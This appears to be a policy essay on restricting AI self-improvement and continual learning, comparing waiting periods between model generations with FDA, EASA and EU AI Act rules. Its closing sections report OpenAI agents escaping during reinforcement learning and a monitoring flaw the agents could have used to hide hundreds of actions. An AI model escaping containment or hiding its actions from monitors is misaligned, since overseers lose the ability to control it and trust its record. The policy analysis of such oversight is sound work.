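A wait costs a developer less time than it might seem, because its researchers can go on using the previous model. Roughly,

time lost = wait × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new one)

If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets the developer back 90 × (1 − 2/2.5) = 18 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait sets it back about three. But if the new model made research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait would set the developer back 72 days. The rule therefore restrains a developer most, as it should, when a new model speeds up research most.

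The waiting period also limits how many generations of AI can follow one another in a year. If each model could build its successor in a week, a 14-day wait would allow about 17 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow fewer than four.

The main technical weakness of a waiting period is that it has to start on a particular day. A developer might train one model for months and use unfinished versions of it for research along the way. It could also make many small improvements, none substantial enough to trigger the rule. A model that learned continually would never finish training. A waiting period therefore works best alongside frozen weights, or with a rule that starts the wait whenever a model gains a certain amount of capability.

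Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which research is exempt. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves its safety, but it also makes the model a better product and perhaps a better AI researcher. The objection is strong against the voluntary version, and a law would need an independent person to judge the difficult cases. In September, Amodei suggested that limits on using AI to improve AI might be easier to get around than assessments of how a model behaves, but he now asks for both.

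Some opponents think the government would be the problem. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could block it. He also thinks that only the incumbents can afford the lawyers such rules require, so the incumbents would write the rules. The first point is a good reason to limit an agency's powers and allow appeals. The second is less convincing for a rule that applies only to developers at or near the frontier, since it would not delay a startup that makes videos.

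Others think the 90-day wait is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If 90 days of study would not reveal that a model was dangerous, only a longer delay or a ban would protect people from it. Amodei rejects both a ban and a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first. He says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of the full 90 days would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and further waits could use up the rest unless export controls also slowed Chinese developers.

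Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He is more worried that companies will follow only the letter of any law. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own policy separate, and he doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

Anthropic has not yet turned the proposal into legislation. A draft bill it shared with congressional offices in September left out the ideas on pacing. The head of its federal affairs team said some of those ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model that lacked sufficient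 safeguards.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had earlier proposed that each laboratory set its own speed limit, with an exception if keeping to it would let a demonstrably less cautious competitor pull ahead. This closely resembles the exception that eventually nullified Anthropic's pledge to pause. If the law required all American developers to wait, none could use domestic competition as an excuse to go ahead. This may be why AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation could come before an international agreement.

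### Medical software that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent years working out how to approve a product that will change, a problem AI developers are only starting to face. In a 2019 discussion paper, it said that the AI devices it had approved typically used "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use and always give the same result for the same input. A company generally had to apply again if it retrained its software in a way that could significantly affect safety or performance.

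This made the software easy to check but slow to improve. A company might leave a known weakness in place because fixing it required another application, which the FDA aims to review in 90 days. The 2019 paper suggested letting companies describe future changes in the first application instead. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance two years later.

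A company that wants to use this route submits a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans might allow the company to retrain the software twice a year on scans from new hospitals, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that passes can go to hospitals without another application. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to apply to the FDA again.

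The FDA replaced a ban on unapproved changes with a rule that allows changes within approved limits. This greatly reduced the burden on companies and kept most of the safety benefit. The guidance even covers changes that software makes automatically, provided the company has specified them and can show how it will test them.

This works because the software does one task. The test scans have correct answers, and a company can say in advance which mistakes matter. Nobody could write an equally complete plan for an assistant that both drafts contracts and helps with chemistry homework.

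### Aircraft that don't learn in flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been stricter so far. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team, but only if the model learns before approval and then stays frozen. A manufacturer that wanted a flight system to keep learning in service would find no method there for showing that the system was safe.

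Manufacturers can still benefit from experience by recording what happens in service, retraining a model on the ground and seeking approval for the new version. Drexler recommended much the same arrangement for AI in general. It suits aviation particularly well because a single aircraft hardly ever meets a rare emergency it could learn from. Airlines also don't want two aircraft of the same type to respond differently to the same pilot.

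The freeze therefore puts little burden on this industry, and every manufacturer that wants European approval faces the same regulator. But the concept paper is guidance for a young technology, and the agency may well extend it to systems that learn in service once researchers find a convincing way to check them.

### The European AI Act and its gaps

The EU AI Act allows continual learning in high-risk systems, which include software for choosing job applicants or assessing loan applications. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes part of what it learns from. For example, a recruitment tool might learn from the careers of people a firm hired, although the firm only interviewed applicants the tool had recommended. The data would then leave out any good candidates the tool had rejected.

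Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider planned and recorded in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plan, but with weaker checks. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider does the assessment itself, so the company that wants a change also decides whether it had planned for it, and a vague plan could cover almost any change.

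The articles also apply only to high-risk uses. General-purpose models are subject to separate rules, which are stricter above a threshold of training computation. Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* why such rules may fail once models learn from their users. A regulator can infer less from the computation used before release if the model has gained abilities since. An audit before release also goes out of date, for example if a model slowly picks up dangerous knowledge while working in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory.

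Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes care to prevent racial discrimination, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent didn't intend the change and probably couldn't have detected it, while the developer could have detected it but no longer controlled the model. Rules aimed at a developer's general conduct would have the same problem, because an important part of the training would happen after the developer had finished.

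Restrictions on learning are easier to enforce when a company hosts every copy of a model on its own servers. It can then compare each copy with the version that passed the tests and stop the ones that have drifted. But it would have to monitor what customers were doing, and Wilf-Townsend warns that this would raise real privacy concerns. Nobody could reliably make these checks on models that learn on users' own computers. Cursor's live training avoids most of these problems because the company produces one new version for everyone and tests it before release.

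A version of the FDA's approach might work for general-purpose models if it limited the results of updates instead of listing the changes. A developer could promise that no update would push the model's refusal rate on harmful requests more than two percentage points below that of the version regulators approved. But detecting a drop that small would take far more than the 35 harmful requests in Kaplan's study, and someone would have to keep the test requests out of the training data.

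### When restrictions hold

The restrictions most likely to last let developers keep most of what they wanted. OpenAI can train agents on stored web pages, and a medical company with an approved plan can still improve its software, so neither has much to gain from fighting the restriction. The FDA's experience also suggests that when a restriction is too burdensome, people who care about safety should look for a less burdensome version before opponents get rid of the restriction altogether.

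A visible failure can bring in a restriction quickly, but the restriction usually targets that particular failure. OpenAI responded to the agents' escapes in July and September by improving its monitoring and cutting its training off from the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning as soon as it thought it could contain the agents, rather than returning to imitation training, and is trying to fix the rewards. Of the five restrictions on ghostwheel's list, the slowdowns of 2026 brought back only a small part of the ban on self-improvement, through Anthropic's 14-day wait.

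Failures have a more lasting effect when they lead to a law. In 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured thousands of women, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve medical devices before sale. That power has lasted half a century, through many changes in technology and government. It applies to every company that sells devices in the United States, so no manufacturer can win customers by skipping the review. AI developers have so far responded to warnings mostly with promises about their own conduct.

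Any such law would also depend on outsiders being able to check that companies obey it. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not given them all the access that implies, partly to protect trade secrets. Even so, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but by 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they could not yet report that they had verified the repairs.
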